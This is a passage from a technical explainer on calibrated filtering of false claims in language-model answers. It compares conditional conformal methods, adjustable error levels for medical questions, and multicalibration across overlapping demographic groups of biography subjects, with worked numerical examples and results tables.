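A curve fitted only to calibration data follows the quirks of those data, so it tends to do worse on new questions. In simulations, Gibbs and colleagues found noticeable under-coverage when ordinary quantile regression had only 10 or 20 calibration points per feature.

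They solve this by including the new question in the fit. Its features are available, but nobody has labelled its claims, so its conformity score is unknown. The method therefore considers possible values for the score.

1. Suppose that the new answer's conformity score is S.
2. Fit the curve g to the n calibration scores and S together.
3. Check whether S is at or below the fitted threshold for the new question.
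4. Use the largest S that passes this check as the threshold.

With one threshold for everyone, this gives the same result as the ranking method. If we add a score of 0.90 to the ten scores above, the total loss is lowest at 0.81. The added score fails the check because it is higher than 0.81, and so would any other score above 0.81. The largest value that passes is 0.81, the ninth of the ten scores, so it becomes the threshold. Software does not have to try every value, because Gibbs and colleagues provide an efficient way to find the threshold.

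The guarantee follows from a property of the minimum. When the fit includes the new answer's true conformity score, no small change to the curve can reduce the total loss. Suppose we shift the curve slightly, by an amount proportional to f(X) at each question. If no score lies exactly on the curve, the total loss stays level only if

f(X₁)(Z₁ − (1−α)) + … + f(Xₙ₊₁)(Zₙ₊₁ − (1−α)) = 0

where Z is 1 for each answer whose conformity score is at or below the curve. The fit treats all n+1 questions alike, and exchangeability means that any of them could have been the new one. The new question's term is therefore zero on average, which is the coverage condition.

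This argument works only for weightings whose shape the curve could take. A curve based on page views gives guarantees for weightings based on page views, but not for weightings based on people's professions or nationalities.

Gibbs and colleagues designed the method for prediction sets, so Cherian and colleagues had to adapt it. They also require that an empty answer pass and that deleting more claims never turn a pass into a failure. Both requirements are met when the standard is a maximum number of false claims.

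### The randomised cutoff

In practice, some scores lie exactly on the fitted curve and count as passes, so coverage can exceed the target. When the features are group labels and the scores have no ties, Gibbs and colleagues prove that the excess for a group is at most the number of groups divided by the product of n+1 and the group's share of questions. With five groups and 5,890 calibration biographies, this bound is about 0.2 percentage points for the largest group and 5.7 for the smallest. Ties could make the excess larger, and agreement scores often tie because an average over five answers can take only eleven values.

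The filter can remove the excess by choosing its threshold partly at random. In the ten-score example, a threshold of 0.81 protects a new answer with probability 9/11, or 82%, and a threshold of 0.72 protects it with probability 8/11, or 73%. If the filter uses 0.81 four times out of five and 0.72 otherwise, the probability is 0.8 × 9/11 + 0.2 × 8/11, or exactly 80%.

For a fitted curve, the odds come from the optimisation problem. Each possible score S has a number η, which is −α if S is below the curve, 1−α if S is above it, and somewhere in that range if S is on it. The filter draws a random number U uniformly between −α and 1−α, and uses the largest S whose η is no greater than U. In the example, η is 0 for values of S between 0.72 and 0.81. With probability 80%, U is at least 0 and the filter uses 0.81.

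Cherian and colleagues prefer this version because its coverage is exact and it deletes slightly less. Its drawback is that it could keep a claim on one draw and delete it from the same answer on another.

### One quantile for each separate group

The features can also be group labels, with a value of 1 for questions in the group and 0 for all others. If every question belongs to exactly one group, the curve g becomes a list of numbers, one threshold per group. The total loss is then a sum of separate parts:

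total loss = loss in group 1 at β₁ + loss in group 2 at β₂ + … + loss in group K at β_K

Each threshold affects only its own group's part of the total, so minimising the total means finding each group's quantile separately. The new question affects only its own group's threshold. Without randomisation, this is the same as per-group calibration.

Suppose five of the ten scores, 0.15, 0.28, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.63, belong to well-known people, and the other five, 0.34, 0.55, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.93, belong to obscure people. With an 80% target, the rank in each group is ⌈6 × 0.8⌉ = 5, so the threshold is 0.63 for well-known people and 0.93 for obscure people, compared with 0.81 for everyone under the global-threshold filter. The filter would now keep a claim with a score of 0.75 in a well-known person's biography and remove a claim with a score of 0.90 from an obscure person's.

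Regression is useful when groups overlap or when a feature is a quantity, such as page views. But each added feature makes the curve more flexible. Once there are at least as many independent features as questions in the fit, the curve can fit every score exactly, including any value we try for the new answer. Every value then passes the check, so the filter deletes the whole answer.

### More claims for popular people, fewer for rare ones

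In the main comparison, the conditional filter had accurate coverage at every level of popularity, unlike the global-threshold filter. Cherian and colleagues' theory does not guarantee this for the five groups, although they say it predicted the result. The guarantee does not apply because the filter used the cubic curve, and no cubic curve equals 1 for people with fewer than 100 views and 0 for everyone else. A cubic that spans roughly 100,000 views also changes very little between 50 and 500, so the rare and very rare groups must have received almost the same threshold. Their accurate coverage is therefore an experimental result, and for the very rare group it is based on few people. In additional tests, the researchers used the five groups as features, which extends the guarantee to each group.

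The conditional filter achieved this by keeping more claims than the global-threshold filter for frequently viewed people and fewer for rarely viewed people. The global threshold had been stricter than necessary for frequently viewed people, so their biographies could be longer and still meet the target, although more of them would fail. Biographies of rarely viewed people became more reliable but shorter.

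Cherian and colleagues measured retention over all claims, true and false, so it is unclear how much true information readers lose from the shorter biographies. GPT-3.5-Turbo probably made more false claims about little-known people, so even a perfect filter would have deleted more from their biographies. Because the scores were imperfect, the filter probably also deleted some true claims, and readers may have few other places to find facts about these people.

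## Medical answers with an adjustable probability of being correct

A filter with a fixed 90% target must shorten an answer whenever its scores are poor, sometimes to almost nothing. For example, in a second experiment, this one on medical questions, Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. It replied that the vaccine is for adults aged 50 and over, that it takes two doses two to six months apart, that people should have it once in their lifetime, and that a healthcare provider can give personal advice. The global-threshold filter with a 90% target deleted nearly the whole reply. Another filter kept nearly all of it, but the guaranteed probability that no false claim remained was only 63%.

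The second filter used a 63% probability of being correct because its target was to keep at least 70% of the claims. It also used better factuality scores, so the lower probability explains only part of the difference. The longer answer has a 37% chance of containing at least one false claim, and the filter does not show which claims are false.

Cherian and colleagues' *level-adaptive conformal prediction* keeps roughly the same share of claims in each answer and lets the guaranteed probability of being correct vary from question to question. The biography filters instead fixed that probability and let the length of the answer vary.

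### The medical questions

The questions come from MedLFQA, a benchmark that Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024) assembled in *OLAPH* from four existing collections of health questions. Cherian and colleagues removed about 100 prompts that had nothing to do with health, which left 4,851 questions.

| Source | Questions | Who wrote the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | 3,047 | GPT-4 |
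| K-QA | 1,077 | Medical experts for about 200, GPT-4 for the rest |
| MedicationQA | 627 | Medical experts |
| LiveQA | 100 | Medical experts |

GPT-4 therefore wrote about four-fifths of the reference answers. To check their quality, Jeong and colleagues asked three doctors to compare GPT-4's answers with the expert answers in K-QA. The doctors judged that GPT-4's answers showed better reasoning, left out less of the important information and were less likely to cause harm. But an answer that is better overall can still contain a mistake, and that mistake would lead to wrong labels.

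As with the biographies, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and GPT-4o split them into claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo then checked whether the reference answer supported each claim, so a true claim that the reference omits may count as false. This is a particular risk in MedicationQA, the source of the shingles question, because its reference answers are on average less than half as long as those in HealthSearchQA.

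For biographies, Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer. For medical answers they allowed none.

### Choosing a level for each question

The ten invented conformity scores from earlier show how the right level can differ between answers. The table gives the threshold for four targets and the number of claims that would remain in each of two invented ten-claim answers.

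| Target | Threshold | Claims kept, answer A | Claims kept, answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | 1 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 4 | 7 |
| 70% | 0.72 | 6 | 8 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 7 | 9 |

Answer B keeps seven claims at a target of 80%, and answer A keeps seven at a target of 60%. The usual guarantee requires a target that does not depend on the calibration data. Building such a table for every new answer and taking the highest target that keeps enough claims would violate this requirement, because the thresholds in the table come from the calibration set.

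Choosing a coverage level after seeing the resulting lists undermines the coverage guarantee, much as trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked undermines a statistical test. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) illustrates the temptation with a doctor whose system lists seven possible diagnoses at 99% coverage and three at 98%, a case in which most doctors would prefer the shorter list.

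Chance affects a claim filter's threshold. If the calibration set happens to contain few high-scoring false claims, the 90% threshold will be too low. The filter then keeps many claims, so the designer is happy to promise 90%. If chance makes the threshold too high, the designer promises a lower probability instead. As a result, the designer promises 90% mostly when the filter is least likely to achieve it.

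Cherian and colleagues avoid this by learning the level from separate data before calibration begins.

1. On a separate set of labelled answers, find the smallest error level at which the filter would keep 70% of each answer's claims.
2. Fit a function, α(X), that predicts this level from features of the question and answer.
3. Fit the threshold on the calibration set by quantile regression, as for the biographies, but give each question its own error level α(X) in the pinball loss.
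4. Filter the new answer with the resulting threshold and report the *stated probability*, 1−α(X), to the reader.

The third step changes how heavily the fit penalises a threshold that is too low. With an error level of 0.1, the penalty is nine times that for a threshold that is too high by the same amount. With the shingles answer's level of 0.37, it is only 1.7 times as large, so the fit produces a lower threshold and the filter keeps more claims.

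Because α(X) is a prediction, the filter can miss the 70% retention goal for a particular answer. The guarantee covers the stated probability, not how much text the filter keeps.

Using separate data also requires many labelled questions. Each run of the experiment used 2,354 questions for calibration and 500 for testing, which leaves about 2,000 for learning the levels and improving the scores. A designer with only a few hundred labelled answers would struggle to split them this way.

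### A version that allows later choices

Gauthier and colleagues offer a way to choose the level after seeing the data. Their method replaces ranks with an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1. A simple one divides the new answer's conformity score by the average of all n+1 scores, including the new one. Since a number with an average of 1 can rarely be very large, the new score is unlikely to be many times the average. The resulting guarantee is

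E[(failure rate at the chosen level α) / α] ≤ 1

The actual failure rate divided by the promised one is at most 1 on average, so the actual rate can exceed the promised rate in some cases if it is low enough in others. Suppose a system's promised failure rate is 10% half of the time and 40% the other half, and its actual rates are 15% and 20%, respectively. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, which average exactly 1, even though the actual rate exceeds the promised 10% half of the time.

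Gauthier and colleagues developed the method for prediction sets, and they describe the loss of precision at a fixed error level as slight in that setting. The loss could be severe for a claim filter. The ten invented scores sum to 5.29, so at an error level of 0.2 the method's formula gives a threshold of 5.29 / (11 × 0.2 − 1), or about 4.4. No factuality score exceeds 1, so the filter would delete every claim, whereas the ranking method gave a threshold of 0.81. Rescaling the scores might reduce the problem.

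### What the stated probability means

As before, let Z be 1 if a filtered answer contains no false claim and 0 if it does. Cherian and colleagues prove that, with the randomised threshold,

E[f(X) × (Z − (1−α(X)))] = 0, for every weighting f in the chosen collection

The only change from the condition for biographies is that the fixed target 1−α has become the stated probability 1−α(X). To see what this implies, give a weight of 1 to questions that belong to a group G and have a stated probability in a band I, and a weight of 0 to all others. The condition becomes

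P(Z = 1 | group G, band I) = E[1−α(X) | group G, band I]

Suppose G is the set of questions about medicines and I is the range from 70% to 80%. If the stated probabilities in this range for answers to these questions average 76%, then 76% of those answers will contain no false claim. Cherian and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with that forecast.

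The guarantee holds only for the combinations of group and band that the designer includes in the fit. Five sources and seven bands make 35 combinations, and some would have too few calibration questions to set a useful threshold. LiveQA, for example, would contribute about 50 questions, or about seven per band if they were spread evenly.

An adjustable level also changes what fairness between groups means. For example, a filter's answers could be labeled 80% likely to be correct for common illnesses and 60% for rare ones, with both figures accurate. A filter with one global threshold might produce correct answers at those same rates but label all of them 70%. The adjustable filter doesn't remove the difference between the groups, but readers with rare illnesses can see that their answers are less reliable.

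A stated probability is still an average over similar questions, so it can be too high for some answers and too low for others. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) warns that enthusiasts often describe conformal guarantees as if they held for each patient. Readers can easily make the same mistake when a number is attached to a single answer, perhaps more easily than with a general 90% target.

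### Learning a better mix of scores

The other way to keep more claims is to improve the scores. In the amoxicillin example, the false claim about flu (0.60) scored higher than the true claim about ulcers (0.55). Suppose another scoring method gives the flu claim 0.30 and the ulcer claim 0.80. Averaging the two methods gives 0.45 for flu and 0.675 for ulcers, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the false claim and keeps the true one.

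*Conditional boosting* is Cherian and colleagues' way of finding the best weights for such a mix. The procedure starts with some weights, calibrates the filter, measures how many claims it keeps, and adjusts the weights to keep more. Choosing the adjustment is difficult because changing the weights changes the conformity scores, which moves the threshold. Cherian and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, they could calculate how the threshold responds to a small change in the weights, and they found an efficient way to do so.

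The word "conditional" refers to the coverage requirement that the filter must satisfy throughout. Earlier work improved scores in a similar way, but for a single threshold with only marginal coverage. Cherian and colleagues found that this can produce poor coverage for some kinds of question. A mix of scores may keep more claims on average by concentrating its failures in one group. Requiring group-conditional coverage during boosting prevents this for the groups included in the fit.

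The weights, like the error level, come from separate data. The final calibration then treats the mix like any other score, so poorly chosen weights would make the filter remove more claims, but the guarantee would still hold.

### Retention and accuracy in the experiment

With a fixed 90% target, the filter kept 39% of claims on average when it used a boosted mix of four scores, compared with 24% when it used the agreement score alone. Even with boosting, it deleted most claims.

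Cherian and colleagues show retention for each source in box plots but do not give the values. They treat K-QA questions with expert reference answers and those with GPT-4 reference answers as separate sources, which makes five sources.

| Filter | Target | Mean retention | Result by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 90% | 24% | Lowest retention in all five |
| Boosted scores | 90% | 39% | Higher than with the agreement score in all five |
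| Boosted scores, adjustable level | Varies | Not printed | At least 70% of claims kept for most answers in each |

HealthSearchQA supplies 63% of the questions, so the means mostly reflect that source. The LiveQA results are the least certain because a test set of 500 would include only about ten of its questions.

The adjustable filter's stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. Cherian and colleagues divided this range into bands five percentage points wide, and in each band the share of clean answers closely matched the stated probability. The theorem predicts this match because the fit included these bands. The test confirms that the method works as intended on real answers, but it provides little evidence about groups outside the fit.

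Noh and colleagues provide a rough baseline for these probabilities. On 2,000 of the same questions, they filtered claims using the SelfCheckGPT agreement score with a simple cutoff and no calibration. This kept 97% of the claims, and 56% of the answers contained no false claim. A promised probability of 63% is therefore only a little better than what a reader could expect from a typical, almost unfiltered answer. The adjustable filter is mainly useful for distinguishing answers with an 85% chance of containing no false claim from those with a 50% chance.

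Retention figures from different experiments are harder to compare. In Noh and colleagues' tests on these 2,000 questions, the global-threshold filter with a 90% target kept 2% of claims, compared with the 24% that Cherian and colleagues report for their baseline.

### Fixed or adjustable promises

Noh and colleagues object to adjustable error levels in medicine and other fields where mistakes are costly. They argue that a filter in these fields should guarantee with high probability that no false claim remains. A filter that raises its error level to keep more text is hard to use in such settings, even if the longer answers are useful.

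They tested this on 2,000 of Cherian and colleagues' biographies, using 1,500 for calibration and 500 for testing, and allowed no false claims. Their own filter had a fixed 90% target and a separate threshold for each group. They set the adjustable filter's retention goal to their own filter's average retention, so that both would keep about the same amount of text.

| Page views | Coverage, adjustable | Retention, adjustable | Coverage, fixed 90% | Retention, fixed 90% |
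|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 71% | 24% | 91% | 29% |
| Medium | 73% | 26% | 90% | 27% |
| High | 74% | 28% | 90% | 31% |
| All | 72% | 26% | 90% | 28% |

The adjustable filter left a false claim in 28% of biographies, almost three times as many as the fixed filter, and kept slightly less text.

The adjustable filter did not guarantee 90% coverage, so 72% is not a failure if that probability was correctly stated. The filter should be judged by whether its stated probabilities were accurate, which the 72% figure alone cannot show. Noh and colleagues plot the error levels the filter set, which were generally above 0.1, but their table does not compare them with the actual failure rates.

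Readers should still prefer a filter that can keep as much text with 90% coverage, even if the adjustable filter's lower figure is accurate. But the two filters used different factuality scores. The adjustable filter relied on agreement between repeated answers, while Noh and colleagues combined the stated confidence of three newer models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3). Better scores would let an adjustable filter report higher probabilities while keeping the same amount of text, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the adjustable level.

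In a further test, Noh and colleagues gave both methods the same agreement scores and a fixed 90% target on the medical questions, which they grouped by the estimated risk of false claims. Their filter kept 49% of claims in the low-risk group, against 41% for the conditional conformal filter, 46% against 39% in the medium-risk group, and 36% against 22% in the high-risk group. Some of the advantage of Noh and colleagues' method therefore comes from the filter itself. However, neither method had an adjustable level in this test, so it does not bear directly on the dispute.

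A filter with a fixed 90% target can meet it by returning nothing for difficult questions. Someone who wants to know about the shingles vaccine gains little from an answer that avoids errors by leaving almost everything out. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier work on conformal filters for assessing correctness without also assessing whether the remaining text is informative.

The better choice depends on how the answer will be used. A patient preparing questions for a doctor may prefer a fuller answer with a stated 63% probability of being correct, if the patient sees and understands that number. A system that sends dosing instructions without review needs a high minimum probability, which an adjustable filter can provide by withholding every answer that falls below it. If the fit includes the relevant bands, the guarantee then applies to the answers that people see. In the medical experiment,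 however, no stated probability exceeded 85%, so a clinic that insisted on 90% would have had to either withhold every answer or lose more than 30% of the claims.

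## Biographies grouped by overlapping personal attributes

Cherian and colleagues put each person in their biography experiment into one group, based on page views. But people belong to many groups at once, and a filter might fail any of them. A Spanish film actress, for example, is a woman, a European and someone with a screen career. Liu and Wu (2025), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested 77 overlapping groups. With ordinary calibration, the estimated probabilities that single claims were true were off by about 1.5 percentage points overall but by about 24 points in the worst group. Calibration that took the groups into account reduced the worst group's error to about 8 points. Filters for whole biographies also missed their targets in some groups, but accounting for groups helped less with these filters.

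### The people and their groups

Liu and Wu built a dataset called BIO-NQ from 8,541 names in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, because users are likely to ask a language model about the same people. They took five attributes from each person's entry in Wikidata, a database of structured facts linked to Wikipedia.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of Wikidata properties | Under 25, 25–49, 50–99, 100 or more |
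| Nationality | Asia/Pacific, Europe/Middle East, North America, Latin America/Africa |
| Sex or gender | As recorded in Wikidata |
| Professional athlete | Yes or no |
| Entry in IMDb, a film and television database | Yes or no |

A property is a type of recorded fact, such as a date of birth. The number of properties a person has roughly measures how much information about them is available online, so we can call people with fewer than 25 properties *little-documented*.

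A group contains everyone who shares one value, such as all women, or a pair of values, such as all little-documented women. One person can belong to up to 15 groups, five based on single values and ten on pairs. Liu and Wu excluded groups that made up less than 5% of the test set.

Two small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, wrote the biographies, which averaged 24 and 35 claims respectively. Llama 2 also split the biographies into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. A model this small probably mislabels many claims, perhaps more in some groups than in others. Liu and Wu repeated the experiment with ten random splits, each with about 6,833 people for calibration and 1,708 for testing.

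### Single claims and whole biographies

The experiment covers two tasks. The first is to assign each claim a probability of being true, without deleting any claims. Calibration here means adjusting these probabilities until, for example, 80% of the claims rated at 80% are true. The second task, described in earlier sections, is to delete claims with a filter so that a chosen share of biographies contain no false ones.

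A method that succeeds at the first task may still fail at the second, because a long biography can easily contain a false claim even if every probability is accurate.

### Calibration error within a group

Suppose a method assigns probability p to some claims. Its error at that level is the share of those claims that are true, minus p. The *squared calibration error* is the average over all claims of the squared error at each claim's level. Squaring prevents probabilities that are too high at one level from cancelling those that are too low at another.

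The same calculation for the claims in one group g gives the group's error:

error(g) = average over g's claims of (share of g's claims at level p that are true − p)²

A method is *multicalibrated* if this error is small in every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. The usual definition sets a tolerance, ε, and requires

error(g) < ε / (share of all claims that belong to g)

This allows larger errors in smaller groups. If ε is 0.001, the limit for all claims together is 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about 3 percentage points. The limit for a group with 5% of the claims is 0.02, or about 14 points. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports a worst-group error adjusted for group size, because an unadjusted measure can be small for a small group even when the group's probabilities are badly wrong. Liu and Wu's worst-group figures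 also don't scale down the errors of small groups.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to protect against discrimination in predictions about people, such as whether they will repay a loan. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied it to language models' answers in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They point out that a model can be too confident when it cites academic papers and not confident enough when it names state capitals, even if its confidence is right on average. They formed groups by clustering similar questions or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics. Liu and Wu extended the method to individual claims within longer texts.

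### Why overlapping groups need a joint solution

A designer can calibrate each group separately if the groups do not overlap. If they do, a biography of a Spanish actress might need one threshold because she is a woman, another because she is European and a third because she has an IMDb entry.

One option is to divide people by every combination of attributes. With two genders, the five attributes give 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 combinations, with an average of 53 calibration biographies each. Many combinations would have far fewer, and with a 90% target, the filter needs at least nine biographies in a group before it can keep any claims.

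Another option, from Barber and colleagues, is to give each person the strictest threshold among their groups. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, point out that this systematically exceeds the coverage target. A claim filter using this method would therefore delete more claims than necessary. Liu and Wu instead tested two kinds of method that fit all the groups together.

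### Correcting the worst group first

*Patching* finds the group with the largest error, corrects it, and repeats. Suppose a model rates 1,000 claims as 75% likely to be true, and these invented results show how many are.

| Subject of the claim | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-documented women | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Little-documented men | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Other women | 300 | 230 | 77% |
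| Other men | 500 | 430 | 86% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

The 75% probability is exactly right for the claims overall. But only 90 of the 200 claims about little-documented people (45%) are true, so it is 30 points too high for them. For claims about women, 280 of 400 (70%) are true, so it is 5 points too high.

The method starts with the group that has the largest squared error after multiplying by the group's share of the claims. The result is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018 for little-documented people, 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.001 for women, and below 0.018 for the other groups. The first patch therefore lowers the probability from 75% to 45% for all 200 claims about little-documented people.

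This changes the error for women too. Among the claims about women, 300 still have a probability of 75%, but 77% of them are true, so the probability is now slightly too low. If the designer had calculated the two corrections separately and added them, claims about little-documented women would have received 75 − 30 − 5 = 40%, although 50% of them are true. The method avoids this by recalculating every group's error after each patch.

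Each patch reduces the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the truth, here by 0.018. Since that difference cannot fall below zero, the process must end. Liu and Wu found the standard stopping rule too cautious and instead stopped when results on the calibration set no longer improved. Their version, IGHB, therefore lacks the usual proof that every group ends up within a set tolerance.

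The patching method for whole biographies, MVSC, adjusts thresholds. It starts with the global threshold and finds the group whose coverage is furthest from the target, again weighted by size. It then gives everyone in that group the threshold the group would have on its own. A later patch can overwrite an earlier one. For example, if little-documented people receive a threshold of 0.93 and a later patch gives all women 0.85, the threshold for little-documented women falls to 0.85.

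Jung and colleagues' original method avoids this by patching only people who are in the same group and currently have the same threshold. It also aims for *multivalid coverage*, a stronger guarantee that must hold within each group at each threshold. Suppose half of a group has a threshold of 0.5 and 80% coverage, and the other half has a threshold of 0.9 and 100% coverage. The group as a whole meets a 90% target, but its coverage is not multivalid. Liu and Wu use "multivalid" more loosely, for coverage that holds within each group.

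### Regression with a term for each group

The other kind of method fits one formula to all the data. For single claims, the ordinary version is *Platt scaling*, which converts a score into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = λ₀ + λ₁ × score

Liu and Wu's group-aware version, GCULR, adds a number λ_g to z for every group the person belongs to. Suppose a certain score gives a z of 1.1, or a probability of 75%. A term of −1.3 for little-documented people would lower z to −0.2 and the probability to 45%. The same term would lower a 95% probability to about 84%. The regression chooses all the terms together so that it doesn't count overlapping corrections twice when someone belongs to several groups.

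This needs less data than patching because each group has one term rather than a correction at every probability level. But it only guarantees that a group's probabilities are right on average. If claims rated at 90% are true 80% of the time and an equal number rated at 50% are true 60% of the time, the average is correct even though both levels are wrong.

For whole biographies, the regression uses the pinball loss to predict a threshold from the claims' scores, with or without group terms. To save computation, the version with group terms, GCCQR, included terms only for single attributes. For example, it had one term for women and another for little-documented people, but none for little-documented women. Liu and Wu also penalised large terms to limit overfitting, so even groups with their own terms have no exact guarantee.

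### Results for single claims

The table shows the results for Llama's biographies when the starting score measured agreement with four further biographies. The figures are square roots of the reported squared errors, in percentage points. Histogram binning, the ordinary counterpart of patching, replaces each score with the share of true claims among the calibration claims with that score.

| Method | Uses groups | Overall | Average across groups | Worst group |
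|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement score | No | 57 | 58 | 65 |
| Histogram binning | No | 9.4 | 12.6 | 28 |
| Patching | Yes | 1.9 | 5.4 | 12 |
| Platt scaling | No | 1.5 | 8.0 | 24 |
| Regression with group terms | Yes | 1.2 | 3.3 | 7.9 |

After Platt scaling, the squared error was 0.00022 overall and 0.05791 in the worst group, about 263 times as large. Squaring exaggerates the contrast, since the square roots are about 1.5 and 24 percentage points, a ratio of about 16. An error of 24 points is still serious, because claims rated at 80% might be true only 56% of the time.

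The error was largest for little-documented people from Europe or the Middle East. This group also had the largest error for Mistral, where group terms cut it from 24 points to 7. Because these errors are squared, they could come from probabilities that were too high or too low. Too high seems more likely, because language models tend to make more mistakes about people with little written about them.

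The five groups with the largest improvements all consisted of little-documented people who shared another attribute. But a lack of documentation does not explain the whole pattern. With Llama, the error after Platt scaling was only about 5 points for little-documented athletes, compared with 16 for other little-documented people. Grouping people only by their number of Wikidata properties would have hidden this difference.

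Group information helped less in an earlier test by Detommaso and colleagues. They formed groups from a language model's answers about each question, then measured calibration in 16 subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The average squared error across subjects fell from 0.091 to 0.027 with ordinary scaling and to 0.023 with the best group-aware method. They used different groups for fitting than the subject areas they tested, which may explain the small difference.

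They also found that basic patching tends to overfit because it estimates corrections from small sets of examples. On MMLU, it was less accurate than ordinary scaling at predicting which answers were correct. Their improved version corrects larger sets at once and stops when results on separate data no longer improve. Basic patching reduced the error in every group Liu and Wu tested, possibly because they had about 165,000 calibration claims for Llama.

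*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated claims from larger models but did not report results by group. Its results varied widely with the type of question. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the method's average calibration error was 0.6 points on trivia questions and 41 points on questions built around common misconceptions.

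### How much small groups inflate the worst result

The worst of 77 measurements will tend to look bad even if every group has the same true error. The smallest groups each had about 85 people in the test set, and Llama's biographies of them contained roughly 2,000 claims per group. If claims were independent, the noise in the squared error would average at most 5 × 0.25 / 2,000, or about 0.0006, because there are five levels of agreement and the variance of a true-or-false outcome is at most 0.25. Taking the square root gives an error of about 2.5 percentage points.

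But errors about the same person tend to occur together. In the extreme case, all of a person's claims at each level would be true or false together. The variance would then be about 0.25 / 85 = 0.003, which gives a standard deviation of about 5 points. Noise of this size could account for part of the 8 points that remain after the correction, but not for the original 24. The same group was also the worst for both language models and with both ordinary calibration methods, which would be unlikely if chance were the main cause.

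Noise matters much more in Liu and Wu's second test, which used the 683 people from FActScore. A group could have as few as seven test biographies. With Llama, group terms reduced the worst error only from 22 points to 19. By the same rough calculation, noise in a group of seven could produce an error of 8 points if claims were independent and 19 in the extreme case. The remaining error may therefore be weak evidence about the method.

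### Errors that cancel out within a group

Group-aware methods calibrate only the groups they are given, and opposite errors can cancel out within one of those groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. After multicalibration by topic, 74.7% of its computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence were correct, so the group seemed well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when its reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise. Average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

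Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on such features of the reasoning. Compared with grouping by topic alone, this lowered the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness by 4.5–15.0% across four sets of questions. A biography filter could use the same approach if the model's reasoning were available.

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that multicalibration has seen little use in industry partly because practitioners struggle to specify the groups. They add that existing methods are hard to apply to large datasets and may make predictions worse in other ways. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained with ordinary calibration did better across groups than models trained on less data because some was held out for a separate multicalibration step.

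### Results for whole biographies

Liu and Wu tested coverage targets from 50% to 90% for whole biographies. The ordinary filters met these targets overall, but in some settings their coverage in individual groups differed from the target by an average of up to 10 percentage points. Both kinds of group-aware method reduced this average error, though by less than they had for single claims.

The next table gives results for a 90% target and the agreement score. For each method, it compares the filter with and without group information in the five groups that improved most and the five that worsened most. Each figure is the average distance between coverage and the target, in percentage points, whether coverage was too high or too low.

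| Model and method | Most improved: without groups | With groups | Most worsened: without groups | With groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, patching | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Mistral, patching | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama, regression | 5.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Mistral, regression | 7.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The largest gains came from adding group terms to regression, in groups of little-documented people. In Mistral's biographies of little-documented North Americans, for example, the error fell from 8.0 points to 1.4. Regression without group terms had larger errors in these groups than the simple global threshold, so much of the gain made up for that weakness. With group terms, regression was about as accurate as patching.

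The changes from patching are small enough to be partly noise. In a group of 85 test biographies with 90% coverage, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 3 points, and averaging over ten splits removes only part of this noise. Picking the five largest improvements and the five largest declines after seeing the results also exaggerates both the gains and the losses.

Liu and Wu suggest that the corrections may have helped less because there were fewer examples to learn from. A biography provides about 24 labelled claims for the first task but only one conformity score for the second. In the test with 683 people, where a group could have as few as 27 calibration biographies, group-aware filters did not improve average coverage across groups.

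### The cost in deleted claims

Better coverage across groups did not noticeably shorten the biographies on average. When the filters used agreement scores, they kept about as many claims with group information as without it, and left a similar share of biographies empty. But individual biographies could change a lot. At a 90% target, the global threshold kept only one claim about the actor Henry Cavill, that he was born in Jersey. Patching kept four claims and regression with group terms kept nine, all of them labelled true. Liu and Wu chose such examples to show how the filters can differ, so they are not typical.

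Noh and colleagues found a much larger loss of text. They adapted Jung and colleagues' multivalid method to claim filtering and compared it with their own filter, which sets a separate threshold for each group. They tested both filters on 2,000 of Cherian and colleagues' biographies, divided into three groups by the estimated risk of false claims. Both came within two points of the target in every group, but they kept very different amounts of text.

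| Target | Claims kept, multivalid filter | Claims kept, Noh and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3–11% | 40–45% |
| 90% | 1–3% | 23–28% |
| 95% | 1–2% | 9–17% |

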